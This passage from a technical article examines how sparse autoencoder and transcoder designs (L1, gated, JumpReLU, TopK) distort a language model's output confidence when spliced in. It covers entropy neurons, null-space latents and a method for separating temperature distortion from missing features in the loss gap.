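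The neuron's effect is largest on repeated text, where a model can often copy the next token from the earlier occurrence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average from the first occurrence. This reduced output entropy by up to 70%, compared with at most 20% in natural text containing a repeated six-token phrase.

The neuron's activation depends on attention heads several layers earlier. It averaged about 9 on the repeated passages. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one head in layer 5 to attend only to the first token, as heads often do when they have nothing to copy, the activation fell to about 4. When they instead gave the head its average output for repeated text, the activation stayed near 8. The neuron thus seems to respond mostly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and to depend little on which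 token comes next.

So an SAE far from the last layer could still disturb this neuron. If a reconstruction at layer 8 lost the repetition signal, the neuron would presumably activate too weakly, and the model would be overconfident on repeated text. This is a guess, because the experiment changed only the attention head. An SAE after the last layer, or a transcoder in place of the last MLP, could disturb the neuron's effect more directly, because it would have to reproduce the neuron's output.

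### Null-space latents in Gemma 2 2B

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence from SAEs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They studied dense latents, which are active on more than a tenth of tokens and which many researchers had suspected were training artifacts. They removed the directions of the dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained, which learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents didn't have this effect, so the dense signals seem to come from the model rather than from SAE training.

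Some of these signals lie in the null space. Sun and colleagues examined an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 25, the model's last layer. For each latent, they computed the share of its encoder direction's length that falls in the ten weakest directions of the unembedding. Only 0.4% of latents, about 65, had a share above 0.2. Three quarters of those were dense, accounting for 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE.

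The threshold of 0.2 is fairly low. It is about three times the score of a random direction in this model, but a latent that just passes it still has 96% of its squared length outside those ten directions. A "null-space latent" is therefore a latent with an unusually large component in the null space, and ablating one also removes some readable content.

Sun and colleagues ablated the latents with a share above 0.3 by fixing the residual stream along each latent's decoder direction at the value in the decoder bias. They ran this on 10,000 tokens of web text, with 50 random latents for comparison. Some null-space latents shifted the output entropy far more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and ablating its direction lowered the entropy. When they repeated the ablation with the RMSNorm divisor frozen, the change was much smaller but didn't disappear, as one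 would expect if part of the direction is readable.

Latent 14325 has a partner, 13748, that points in nearly the opposite direction. Pairs like this are common among dense latents. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a signal that can be positive or negative along a line. The combined activation of this pair correlates strongly with the model's output entropy.

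Other null-space latents had almost no effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of them carry the signal for attention sinks. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) had already linked the weakest unembedding directions to attention sinks. Sun and colleagues also cite it for the finding that these directions hold a substantial part of the residual stream's length. By the null-space arithmetic, losing these directions can change confidence considerably only if they hold a large share of that length. But if attention sinks depend on the same directions, losing them before the last layer could also change which tokens the model attends to, and changing the temperature would not correct that.

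This experiment ablated directions in the model's own residual stream. It showed that an SAE can find a direction that sets confidence, and that the direction matters, but it did not measure how well the SAE reconstructs the ablated directions.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

If entropy neurons need LayerNorm's divisor, they should stop working when a constant replaces it. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their LayerNorm-free versions of GPT-2, using three entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium and about 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens.

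In the original model, ablating all three neurons lowered the entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by about 0.1%. In the LayerNorm-free model, the same ablation had no measurable effect on either, although the neurons still had long output vectors pointing mostly into the null space. A control model, fine-tuned for just as long with LayerNorm in place, showed a weaker version of the original effect, so fine-tuning alone had evidently weakened the effect somewhat but did not eliminate it as removing the divisor did.

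The mismatch between 3% and 0.1% is roughly what rescaling the logits should produce. Multiplying all the logits by $k$, for $k$ near 1, changes the entropy by about

$$\Delta H \approx -(k-1)\,\text{Var}(z),$$

while the loss of a well-calibrated model rises by only $\tfrac{1}{2}(k-1)^2\,\text{Var}(z)$. The original entropy was 2.86 nats, so 3% is 0.086 nats, and 0.1% of the loss is a little under 0.003 nats. If those two changes came from one common multiplier, it would be about 1.06, with a logit variance of about 1.4. The real multiplier must differ between tokens, so this is only a rough check, but it gives a sensible answer.

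Removing LayerNorm also made GPT-2 Medium overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, or about 12%. Ablating the three neurons accounts for only about a quarter of that fall. The model's expected calibration error, the average difference between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the first figure as 0.0019, but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020.)

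Other evidence also suggests that entropy neurons aren't the whole explanation. Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three entropy neurons in the fine-tuned control version of GPT-2 small. This brought its entropy to about 2.785 nats, the same as the LayerNorm-free version's, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06 nats. Equal average entropy evidently doesn't guarantee equal predictions, or even the right confidence on each token. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without normalization, the attention and MLP sublayers receive more variable inputs and handle uncertainty less well.

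The largest model complicates the picture:

| GPT-2 XL version | Loss (nats) | Entropy (nats) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Here ordinary fine-tuning lowered the entropy more than fine-tuning without LayerNorm. The 12% figure for GPT-2 Medium compares the original model with the LayerNorm-free one, so some of it may also come from fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues also report that ablating the top three neurons in GPT-2 XL moved confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models, which suggests that these neurons don't play the same role at every model size.

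Removing LayerNorm's divisor also caused GPT-2 XL's loss to reach millions of nats per token on three of 10,000 test sequences. These sequences contained characters or combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. A model with LayerNorm can't reach losses this high because its final vector always has about the same length, which limits how far apart two logits can be.

### Confidence has other causes

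Besides length, token frequency neurons also affect confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. It acts directly on the logits and affects some tokens more than others, so if an SAE weakened it, the entropy would change and adjusting the temperature would only partly repair the damage.

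Entropy neurons also do not explain the well-known difference in confidence between base models and their post-trained chat versions. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each model and found largely the same neurons, with very similar weights, before and after post-training. The paper compared weights, though, so the same neurons could still be active to different degrees.

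Entropy neurons affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) tested them on prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. Ablating them changed whether the model's answer came from the prompt or from its training more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. Rescaling can't change the top token, so unless the answers were sampled at random, some of the effect must come from the small part of these neurons' output that directly affects the logits.

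### How an L1 penalty could weaken these directions

None of these experiments tested an L1 SAE. Sun and colleagues examined SAEs from Lieberum and colleagues, which were trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, not their strength. The effect of an L1 penalty on confidence-setting directions is therefore inferred from the algebra.

The penalty weakens a latent on every token where the latent is active, which for a dense latent is most of the text. If the directions that set confidence are dense, as they seem to be in Gemma 2 2B, shrinkage affects them on almost every token. A latent's strength determines whether it vanishes, and a variation smaller than $\lambda/2$ disappears. Being dense doesn't in itself make a latent more likely to vanish, because a dense latent also reduces the squared error on most tokens.

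Suppose a last-layer vector has a readable part of length 8, which the SAE reproduces perfectly, and a null-space part that averages 4. The decoder bias supplies the average, and a pair of opposite latents supplies the deviations from it. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty takes 0.5 off each deviation. Here is the multiplier on the logits for a token where the model is normally unsure and one where it is normally confident:

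| Token | Original null-space part | Logits if the pair shrinks | Logits if the pair is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 6 | × 1.03 | × 1.12 |
| Confident | 2 | × 0.98 | × 0.92 |

Shrinkage pulls the signal that sets confidence towards its average, so the model becomes overconfident on tokens where it should be unsure and underconfident where it should be sure. These errors could leave average entropy almost unchanged, and a single temperature for the whole text couldn't correct both.

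Some indirect evidence suggests that L1 SAEs suppress frequent latents. On Pythia-70m, the latents that Wright and Sharkey found most suppressed were weak and frequently active. In June 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team compared SAE designs and reported that methods that reduce shrinkage often produce dense latents. Its L1 SAE, with an L0 of 38, had 13 latents active on more than 1% of tokens, while a TopK SAE had 54 even at an L0 of 20. But a gated SAE with an L0 of 37 had only 8, so reducing shrinkage doesn't always increase the number of frequent latents. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues likewise found fewer latents active on over 10% of tokens in gated SAEs than in TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. These counts don't show which latents set confidence, and an SAE without a dense latent for a signal might still spread it over many sparse ones.

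Some researchers have considered it an advantage for an SAE to have fewer latents that activate frequently. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* explains that the company chose an L1 SAE partly out of concern about very frequent latents in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. If some of those latents regulate confidence, avoiding them could have a drawback that interpretability scores wouldn't measure.

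We can't determine from the ablations how large that increase in loss is in an ordinary splice. Fixing a direction at its average corresponds to the last column of the table, where the SAE misses the signal entirely, while shrinkage usually removes only part of it. Even removing three neurons completely raised GPT-2 Medium's loss by less than 0.003 nats on ordinary text. Given that model's estimated logit variance of 1.4, a uniform rescaling would have to raise the logits by nearly 40%, and lower the entropy by almost a fifth, to increase the loss by 0.1 nats. An SAE could raise the loss more than removing those three neurons did if it distorted many confidence-setting directions together, but to establish that, we would have to compare the null-space part of its reconstructions with the original, token by token.

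## What gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs change

In an L1-trained SAE, a single number per latent determines both whether the latent is active and how strong it is. Gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs determine these separately, which removes nearly all of the shrinkage. Their reconstructions lack the norm that missing features would contribute, so splicing these SAEs into a model can still distort its confidence.

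### Why one ReLU can't do both jobs

In an appendix to their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the two jobs with a hypothetical latent. Its feature is present on half of the tokens, where the encoder's raw output is around 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The feature is absent on the other half, but interference from other features produces raw outputs around 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

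A ReLU with a threshold of 0 gives the right strength when the feature is present, but it also fires on half of the tokens where the feature is absent. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to 16% of those tokens. However, a ReLU measures strength from its threshold, so a raw output of 2 now gives a strength of 1. Doubling the strengths corrects the average but exaggerates the variation, since raw outputs of 1.5 and 2.5 become strengths of 1 and 3.

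The JumpReLU function avoids the problem. It returns zero up to a threshold $\theta$ and leaves larger values alone:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\theta = 1$, the false alarm rate stays at 16% and a raw output of 2 gives a strength of 2. Gated SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs both amount to an encoder with this function, but they differ in how training sets the threshold.

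### Gated SAEs

A gated SAE has two encoder paths. The gate path computes $\pi(x) = W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}}$, and a latent is active if its entry of $\pi$ is above zero. The magnitude path computes the strength:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}[\pi(x) > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big).$$

A second full encoder would increase the SAE's size by half, so the gating and magnitude paths share their directions. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{mag}}$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ multiplied by a learned factor $e^{r_i}$, so each latent needs only two extra parameters. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the paths separate directions on a one-layer model, the results got slightly worse.

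The training loss has three terms:

$$\|x - \hat x(\tilde f(x))\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\pi_i(x)) + \|x - \hat x_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi(x)))\|_2^2.$$

The squared error of the SAE's actual reconstruction trains the magnitudes and the decoder. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Without the last term, this penalty would push every gate shut, because the yes-or-no step passes no gradient back from the reconstruction. The last term prevents this by penalizing the error in a second reconstruction of $x$, made from the gate's outputs. This reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that it can't alter the dictionary. Unfreezing the copy made the SAEs worse.

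The earlier one-latent example shows how this removes shrinkage. If a strength of $a$ would reconstruct the vector exactly, the gate's output $g$ minimises $(a - g)^2 + \lambda g$ and settles at $a - \lambda/2$, as an ordinary L1 latent does. The penalty doesn't apply to the magnitude path, which returns $a$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $a = 0.6$, the gate's output shrinks to 0.1, but because this is above zero, the latent is active at its full strength of 0.6.

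### JumpReLU SAEs

In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues dropped the L1 penalty and charged a fixed price for each active latent:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat x\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_0,$$

where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of active latents. In the one-latent case, leaving the latent out costs $a^2$ in squared error and using it costs $\lambda$. The latent should therefore be active when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and always at full strength. A $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives a threshold of 0.5, the same cut-off as the gated SAE with $\lambda = 1$.

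The difficulty is learning $\theta$. A tiny change in the threshold usually switches no latent on or off in a given batch, so the loss doesn't move and its gradient is zero. Averaged over all possible text, though, the loss does change smoothly, because raising the threshold switches the latent off on the few tokens whose raw output was just above it. The gradient of this average is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat x) \,\big|\, \pi_i = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i).$$

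Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's raw output and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of raw outputs at the threshold. The expectation is the reconstruction accuracy lost per latent switched off, and $\lambda$ is the penalty avoided. Training estimates the expression from tokens whose raw output falls in a narrow window around $\theta_i$. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased. The count of active latents gives no gradient to the SAE's other weights, so they learn from the squared error alone, and no penalty shrinks the activations.

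### TopK SAEs

The encoder in a TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest raw outputs and sets the rest to zero, with no learned threshold. The SAE is trained on squared error without a penalty.

In June 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether this prevents shrinkage. They kept a trained encoder's choice of active latents and re-optimised only the strengths, as Bal later did with a toy model. In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the strengths rose on average. In TopK SAEs, they changed less and in no consistent direction. The new strengths noticeably lowered both the squared error and the loss after splicing, but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. This agrees with the rescale-and-shift test on gated SAEs.

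Gao and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs gave a lower loss than L1 SAEs when spliced into GPT-2 small, even with the same squared error and the same L0 of 128. An L1 SAE's error seems to do more harm for its size, as the refitted Pythia-70m SAEs also suggested.

A fixed $k$ can shrink complicated tokens more than simple ones. Suppose $k$ is 5 and all latents are perpendicular with strength 1. A token that needs five latents is reconstructed at full length, but a token that needs ten is reconstructed at 71% of its length. If a TopK SAE distorts confidence, the distortion probably varies with how complicated the token is. Gao and colleagues think using the same $k$ for every token is probably suboptimal. BatchTopK, a later version, fixes the total number of active latents across a batch, so some tokens can use more than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*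 reports that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, but that its loss gap results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B are mixed.

### Shrinkage and loss in Gemma-7B

The gated SAE paper has the most detailed published figures for $\gamma$, the factor to divide reconstructions by to minimise squared error. The table pairs L1 and gated SAEs with similar L0. A latent counts as live if it still activates at all.

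| Site in Gemma-7B | L0, L1 / gated | γ, L1 / gated | Loss gap in nats, L1 / gated | Gap removed | Live latents in the L1 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, layer 20 | 24.5 / 24.4 | 0.869 / 1.004 | 0.025 / 0.018 | 30% | 97% |
| Attention output, layer 20 | 18.7 / 18.7 | 0.759 / 1.016 | 0.0065 / 0.0040 | 38% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 27.8 / 28.0 | 0.879 / 0.997 | 0.486 / 0.251 | 48% | 88% |
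| Residual stream, layer 13 | 29.5 / 31.8 | 0.867 / 0.992 | 0.358 / 0.106 | 70% | 65% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 27.6 / 25.9 | 1.022 / 0.999 | 5.25 / 1.46 | 72% | 2% |

Gated training brought $\gamma$ close to 1 at every site. For the L1 SAEs at layer 20 of the residual stream, $\gamma$ fell from 0.879 to 0.773 as the penalty coefficient rose from 0.00005 to 0.00012.

In these five pairs, the improvement in loss tracks the share of dead latents in the L1 SAE, not the amount of shrinkage. The attention SAE's reconstructions shrank the most, but its loss improved less than that of any residual-stream SAE. The SAE in the last row had no shrinkage to remove, and a uniform change in length wouldn't matter at the last layer anyway, yet the loss gap there fell by 72%. Five pairs from different sites are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to attribute the whole improvement to reduced shrinkage.

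Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that, at many sites, gated SAEs need about half the L0 of L1 SAEs for the same loss recovered. At layer 20 of the residual stream, an L1 SAE with 46 active latents had a loss gap of 0.35 nats, and gated SAEs reached the same gap with somewhere between 16 and 28. The L1 SAEs in this comparison had 50% more latents, to offset the extra compute used in gated training. However, L1 SAEs tend to have many barely active latents that raise L0 and contribute little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that pruning these latents might close some of the difference.

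One gated SAE in the paper, at layer 6, had a $\gamma$ of 2.56, so by this measure its reconstructions were far too long, but its loss gap was only 0.05 nats. A few enormous vectors could explain this. $\gamma$ is computed from averages of squared lengths, so a vector ten times as long as the others counts as much as 100 of them and would supply 44% of the total in a 128-token passage. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues leave out the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, where such vectors often occur, so its values of $\gamma$ may not be comparable with the ones above.

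### Better dictionaries or better encoders

The rescale-and-shift test suggested that gated SAEs learn better directions, but another experiment in the same paper complicates this conclusion. Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower algorithm that searches for good latents and strengths separately for each vector.

Gated dictionaries kept a small advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best L1 dictionary, from an SAE trained with about 99 active latents, was nearly as good as the best gated one, from an SAE with about 20. This held even when the search could use far fewer than 99 latents. Gao and colleagues similarly found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applying TopK or a threshold afterwards sometimes worked better than training with a stronger penalty to reach the same sparsity.

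A weak L1 penalty seems to do little harm to the dictionary. An ordinary L1 SAE needs a strong penalty to become sparse, while the newer designs get their sparsity in other ways. Shrinkage would then be one effect of a strong penalty, along with worse feature directions and worse selection of which features are active.

### JumpReLU against gated and TopK

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, at three layers and all three usual sites. For a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs had consistently smaller loss gaps than gated SAEs. They did at least as well as TopK SAEs, and often slightly better.

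All three designs avoid shrinkage, so shrinkage can't explain these differences. The differences are also unlikely to be noise from training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared how far SAEBench's metrics spread across four SAE designs with how much they fluctuate between checkpoints of one training run. The spread was 14 times the fluctuation for squared error, 10 times for KL divergence and 8 times for cross-entropy. These were the most reliable metrics in the suite, but KL and cross-entropy both depend on confidence as well as ranking. Output entropy would help to separate the two, but comparisons of designs rarely report it.

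### Unbiased reconstructions are still too short

Even when $\gamma = 1$, a reconstruction's average squared length is less than the original's by the average squared error. The newer designs therefore also return vectors that are shorter than the originals, and at the last layer this can make these designs indistinguishable from an L1 SAE.

Suppose a last-layer vector consists of one latent with strength 5 and a hundred with strength 0.4, all perpendicular. Its length is 6.40. An L1 SAE with $\lambda = 1$ returns the strong latent at 4.5 and drops the rest. A gated SAE with the same $\lambda$, or a JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5, returns the strong latent at 5 but also drops the rest.

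| Design | Strong latent | Norm ratio | γ | Strong latent's contribution to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.9 | × 1.28 |
| Gated or JumpReLU | 5 | 0.78 | 1 | × 1.28 |

The final normalization rescales both reconstructions to the same vector, so correcting the strong latent's strength doesn't change the output. If that latent supplied the whole of a logit gap of 2, the gap becomes 2.56 in both cases, and the probability of the preferred token rises from 0.88 to 0.93. The correction would help if several latents survived, because an L1 penalty also distorts their relative strengths.

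Even without shrinkage, the variance that SAEs miss can noticeably reduce the norm of their reconstructions. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) trained a gated SAE that explained about 72% of the variance in Pythia-1B's MLP outputs. An unbiased reconstruction that explains this much variance has about $\sqrt{0.72} \approx 0.85$ times the norm of the original, with both norms measured from the average vector. Wright and Sharkey's L1 SAEs had similar norm ratios in the middle layers of Pythia-70m, but shrinkage caused part of that reduction.

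SAEs that find more of the features should produce reconstructions with larger norms. O'Neill and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 on medical text only. These explained 15% to 20% more of the variance and recovered more of the loss than Lieberum and colleagues' general-purpose SAEs, which also use JumpReLU. Neither set uses an L1 penalty, so the improvement presumably comes from features that the general-purpose SAEs missed.

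An SAE trained without an L1 penalty can still raise the language model's loss substantially. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.97 nats for the unmodified Pythia-6.9B and 3.19 for the much smaller Pythia-1.4B on the same text. Splicing a TopK SAE into the larger model raised its loss to 3.20, slightly above the smaller model's.

### Latents that are active on much of the text

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs may also protect confidence through very frequent latents, which are more common in them than in gated SAEs. In the Gemma 2 9B comparison, latents active on over 10% of tokens made up less than 0.06% of each SAE's latents, or fewer than 80. The ranking of the designs was less clear for latents active on over 1% of tokens, and gated SAEs sometimes had more of these.

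The penalties probably explain the difference. In a gated SAE, the penalty on a latent still grows with the output of its gate, so a latent that is both strong and frequent is penalized heavily. A JumpReLU SAE penalizes strong and weak active latents equally, and a TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty and only limits the number of active latents to $k$.

Some frequent latents appear to encode the model's confidence, like the null-space latents that Sun and colleagues found in a JumpReLU SAE. In the earlier example, an L1 penalty pulled such a signal towards its average. A JumpReLU SAE with a threshold of 0.5 would return deviations from the average larger than 0.5 in full, leaving the logits at the right scale, but would still lose smaller ones.

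In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expect that a change to the JumpReLU loss could suppress the very frequent latents, but they warn that it might also lower the SAE's accuracy towards that of gated SAEs. If so, part of JumpReLU's advantage comes from the frequent latents, of which there are fewer than 80. These latents could help partly by better preserving the model's confidence, but they carry other signals too, so testing this would require comparing the output entropy with and without them.

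### Transcoders

Some later transcoders kept the L1 penalty that Dunefsky and colleagues used, including those in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies transcoders to models of gene activity in cells.

Nobody seems to have published $\gamma$ for these transcoders. The formula relating an SAE's $\gamma$ to the size of its penalty term also applies to them, because its derivation uses only the latent strengths and the biases, which transcoders also have. An L1 transcoder should therefore shrink its output much as an L1 SAE does. The closest measurements are for SAEs on MLP outputs. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, most L1 SAEs had a $\gamma$ between 0.85 and 0.92. A transcoder also has to approximate the MLP's computation, so it may well miss more of the MLP's output than an SAE that takes that output as its input. If so, the transcoder's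 output would be even shorter.

Most later transcoders use TopK or JumpReLU. Skip transcoders also add a linear map from the MLP's input to its output. This map has no sparsity penalty, so the part of the MLP's output that is linear in its input keeps its length. An L1 penalty on the latents would pull the output towards this linear part, just as it pulls an SAE's reconstruction towards the decoder bias. Cross-layer transcoders read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's 2025 version combines JumpReLU with a penalty that levels off as a latent gets stronger, so it shrinks weak latents somewhat but strong ones hardly at all.

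A transcoder could damage confidence most at the last MLP, because that layer contains entropy neurons. In Gemma-7B, replacing this MLP's output with zeros raised the loss to 26.1 nats, more than twice the 12.45 of a uniform guess, so without it the model is confidently wrong. At this site, an L1 SAE and a gated SAE, each with about 20 active latents, had loss gaps of 1.17 and 1.38 nats respectively. This was the only MLP or residual-stream site in Gemma-7B where gated SAEs didn't outperform L1 SAEs. Both SAEs had a $\gamma$ of 1.00, so their large loss gaps occurred without shrinkage, but these figures don't show how much of the gap is misplaced confidence.

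### Newer designs from 2026

The adaptive elastic net SAE from *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* weakens the L1 penalty for often-active latents but also penalizes squared strengths. For a single latent with penalty weight $w$, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(a - z)^2 + \lambda_1 w z + \lambda_2 z^2$, and its minimum is at

$$z = \frac{a - \lambda_1 w}{1 + 2\lambda_2}.$$

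Lowering $w$ removes the subtraction but not the division. The remaining division could explain the implied $\gamma$ of about 0.95 on Pythia-70m, since a $\lambda_2$ of about 0.025 would produce that value by itself. The division is less harmful than the subtraction because it weakens perpendicular latents by the same proportion. At the last layer, the final normalization would cancel the division, except for the effect of the decoder bias.

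Wieciech and colleagues' design lets a latent take negative as well as positive values. One such latent could replace the opposite pair that tracks output entropy in Gemma 2 2B. With half as many latents as a standard gated SAE, the design explained nearly the same share of variance or slightly more. Wieciech and colleagues also fitted a calibration slope for each latent and found typical values of 2 to 3, compared with 1.00 for a two-sided version of TopK. They attribute the high slopes to how the design selects latents, not to L1 shrinkage. The slopes describe single latents, so they aren't comparable with $\gamma$.

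*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains SAEs to preserve what a linear readout could extract from the activations. Its guarantee covers readouts newly fitted to the reconstructions, and the paper notes that the model's own frozen weights may not be able to use those reconstructions. This limit is important for confidence because the model's unembedding can't compensate for a change of scale the way a new readout can.

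Much of what the residual stream contains at one layer is predictable from an earlier layer. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear map (plus a constant) between selected layers. They trained each later SAE only on what the map couldn't predict, then added the prediction back when reconstructing. They replaced four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once and compared this method with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs.

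The new SAEs explained less of the variance than the ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level (78% to 86%, compared with 82% to 90%). But they gave a lower loss at every level when each SAE received activations from the unmodified model. With 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.398 nats, 0.138 above the original model's. When each SAE instead received activations already altered by earlier replacements, the ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest active latents, and the new ones did better with 160 and 320.

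The square-root rule gives a norm ratio of about 0.93 for 86% of the variance and about 0.95 for 90%. The rule is only approximate for the new SAEs, because their training doesn't minimise the error of the full reconstruction. But the SAEs with the shorter reconstructions didn't do worse, as they should have if missing length were the main source of the loss gap, so which part of the vector is missing seems to matter more than how much is missing.

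## Separating confidence distortion from missing features in the loss gap

Comparing SAE designs and repairing reconstructions can show what shrinks the loss gap, but neither measures how much of the gap is misplaced confidence. We can measure that with little compute by multiplying all the spliced model's logits by the single number that minimizes its loss and checking how much the gap shrinks. Interpreting the result is harder, because a missing feature can also make the output too flat or too sharp.

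### Splitting the KL divergence

Let $P$ be the original ("clean") model's distribution at one position and $z$ the spliced model's logits. Multiplying the logits by $\beta$, which is the same as setting the temperature to $1/\beta$, gives $q_\beta = \text{softmax}(\beta z)$. Its divergence from the clean distribution is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,q_\beta) = -H(P) - \beta \sum_i P_i z_i + \ln Z(\beta), \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_i e^{\beta z_i}.$$

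Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the two facts needed to minimise this. The first derivative of $\ln Z$ is the average logit under $q_\beta$, and the second is the variance of the logits. A variance can't be negative, so the curve has a single lowest point $\beta^*$, where

$$\sum_i q_{\beta^*,i}\, z_i = \sum_i P_i z_i.$$

The amount that rescaling removes is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,q_1) - \text{KL}(P\,\|\,q_{\beta^*}) = (\beta^* - 1)\sum_i P_i z_i - \ln Z(\beta^*) + \ln Z(1).$$

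Writing out $\text{KL}(q_{\beta^*}\|\,q_1)$ gives the same expression with $q_{\beta^*}$ in place of $P$ in the sum, and at the lowest point those two sums are equal. So the divergence splits exactly:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,q_1) = \underbrace{\text{KL}(q_{\beta^*}\,\|\,q_1)}_{\text{removed by rescaling}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(P\,\|\,q_{\beta^*})}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

The split fails only if the best $\beta$ would be negative, which means the spliced logits tend to be lower for the tokens the clean model prefers.

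Suppose the clean distribution is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and the spliced logits are $(0.9, 0.4, 0)$. The best multiplier is about 1.78.

| Output | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | KL from clean (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.898 | 0 |
| Spliced | 0.497, 0.301, 0.202 | 1.032 | 0.042 |
| Spliced, logits × 1.78 | 0.620, 0.255, 0.125 | 0.905 | 0.007 |

Rescaling removes 0.035 nats of the 0.042-nat loss gap, or 84%. The tokens were already in the right order, so the remaining error is in the spacing between their logits. The gap between the top two logits needed to be stretched by a factor of 1.4 and the gap between the bottom two by 2.7, so no single multiplier could correct both.

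Even after the fit, the entropy is 0.007 nats above the clean model's. This gap equals the remainder because the fitting condition makes the rescaled distribution's entropy equal to $H(P)$ plus the remainder. A spliced model that has lost information should therefore be somewhat less confident than the clean one. If the two have the same average entropy but the spliced model ranks tokens worse, the spliced model is overconfident.

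### One temperature for the whole text or one per token

The same derivation works for a single $\beta$ fitted to many tokens, with averages over tokens in place of the single sums. A global fit detects a model that is too flat or too sharp throughout, but it misses errors that cancel across tokens. In the earlier example of a lost confidence signal, the logits were 1.12 times their proper size on an unsure token and 0.92 times their proper size on a confident one, and the best global multiplier for such a mixture could be close to 1.

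Fitting a separate $\beta$ to each token catches these cases, but it overstates the effect of temperature. For small errors, the share of the KL that rescaling removes is approximately the squared correlation between the logit errors and the logits, with tokens weighted by probability. In the worked example this gives 80%, while the exact share is 84%. When only two tokens are plausible, the correlation is always perfect, so any error that preserves their order looks like pure confidence distortion. With three about equally likely tokens, rescaling would still remove half the KL from a random error on average. Language models often choose between a handful of candidates, so a per-token share of 50% might be weak evidence of confidence distortion. It would need to be compared with the share that the same procedure removes from random logit errors of the same size.

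Per-token fits also have to use the clean distribution as their target. If the target is the token that came next in the text, each fit has only one data point. Mattei and Loureiro prove that when every prediction in the fitting set is correct, the loss keeps falling as $\beta$ grows. Fitting $\beta$ to each next token would therefore drive the loss to zero wherever the model's top token was right.

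A compromise is to let the temperature depend on a few measurable quantities, such as the spliced model's entropy, and to test the fitted rule on other text. The size of the reconstruction error might be another useful input, though it is unknown whether confidence errors correlate with it. Engels and colleagues predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the reconstruction error's squared length with a linear function of the original activation.

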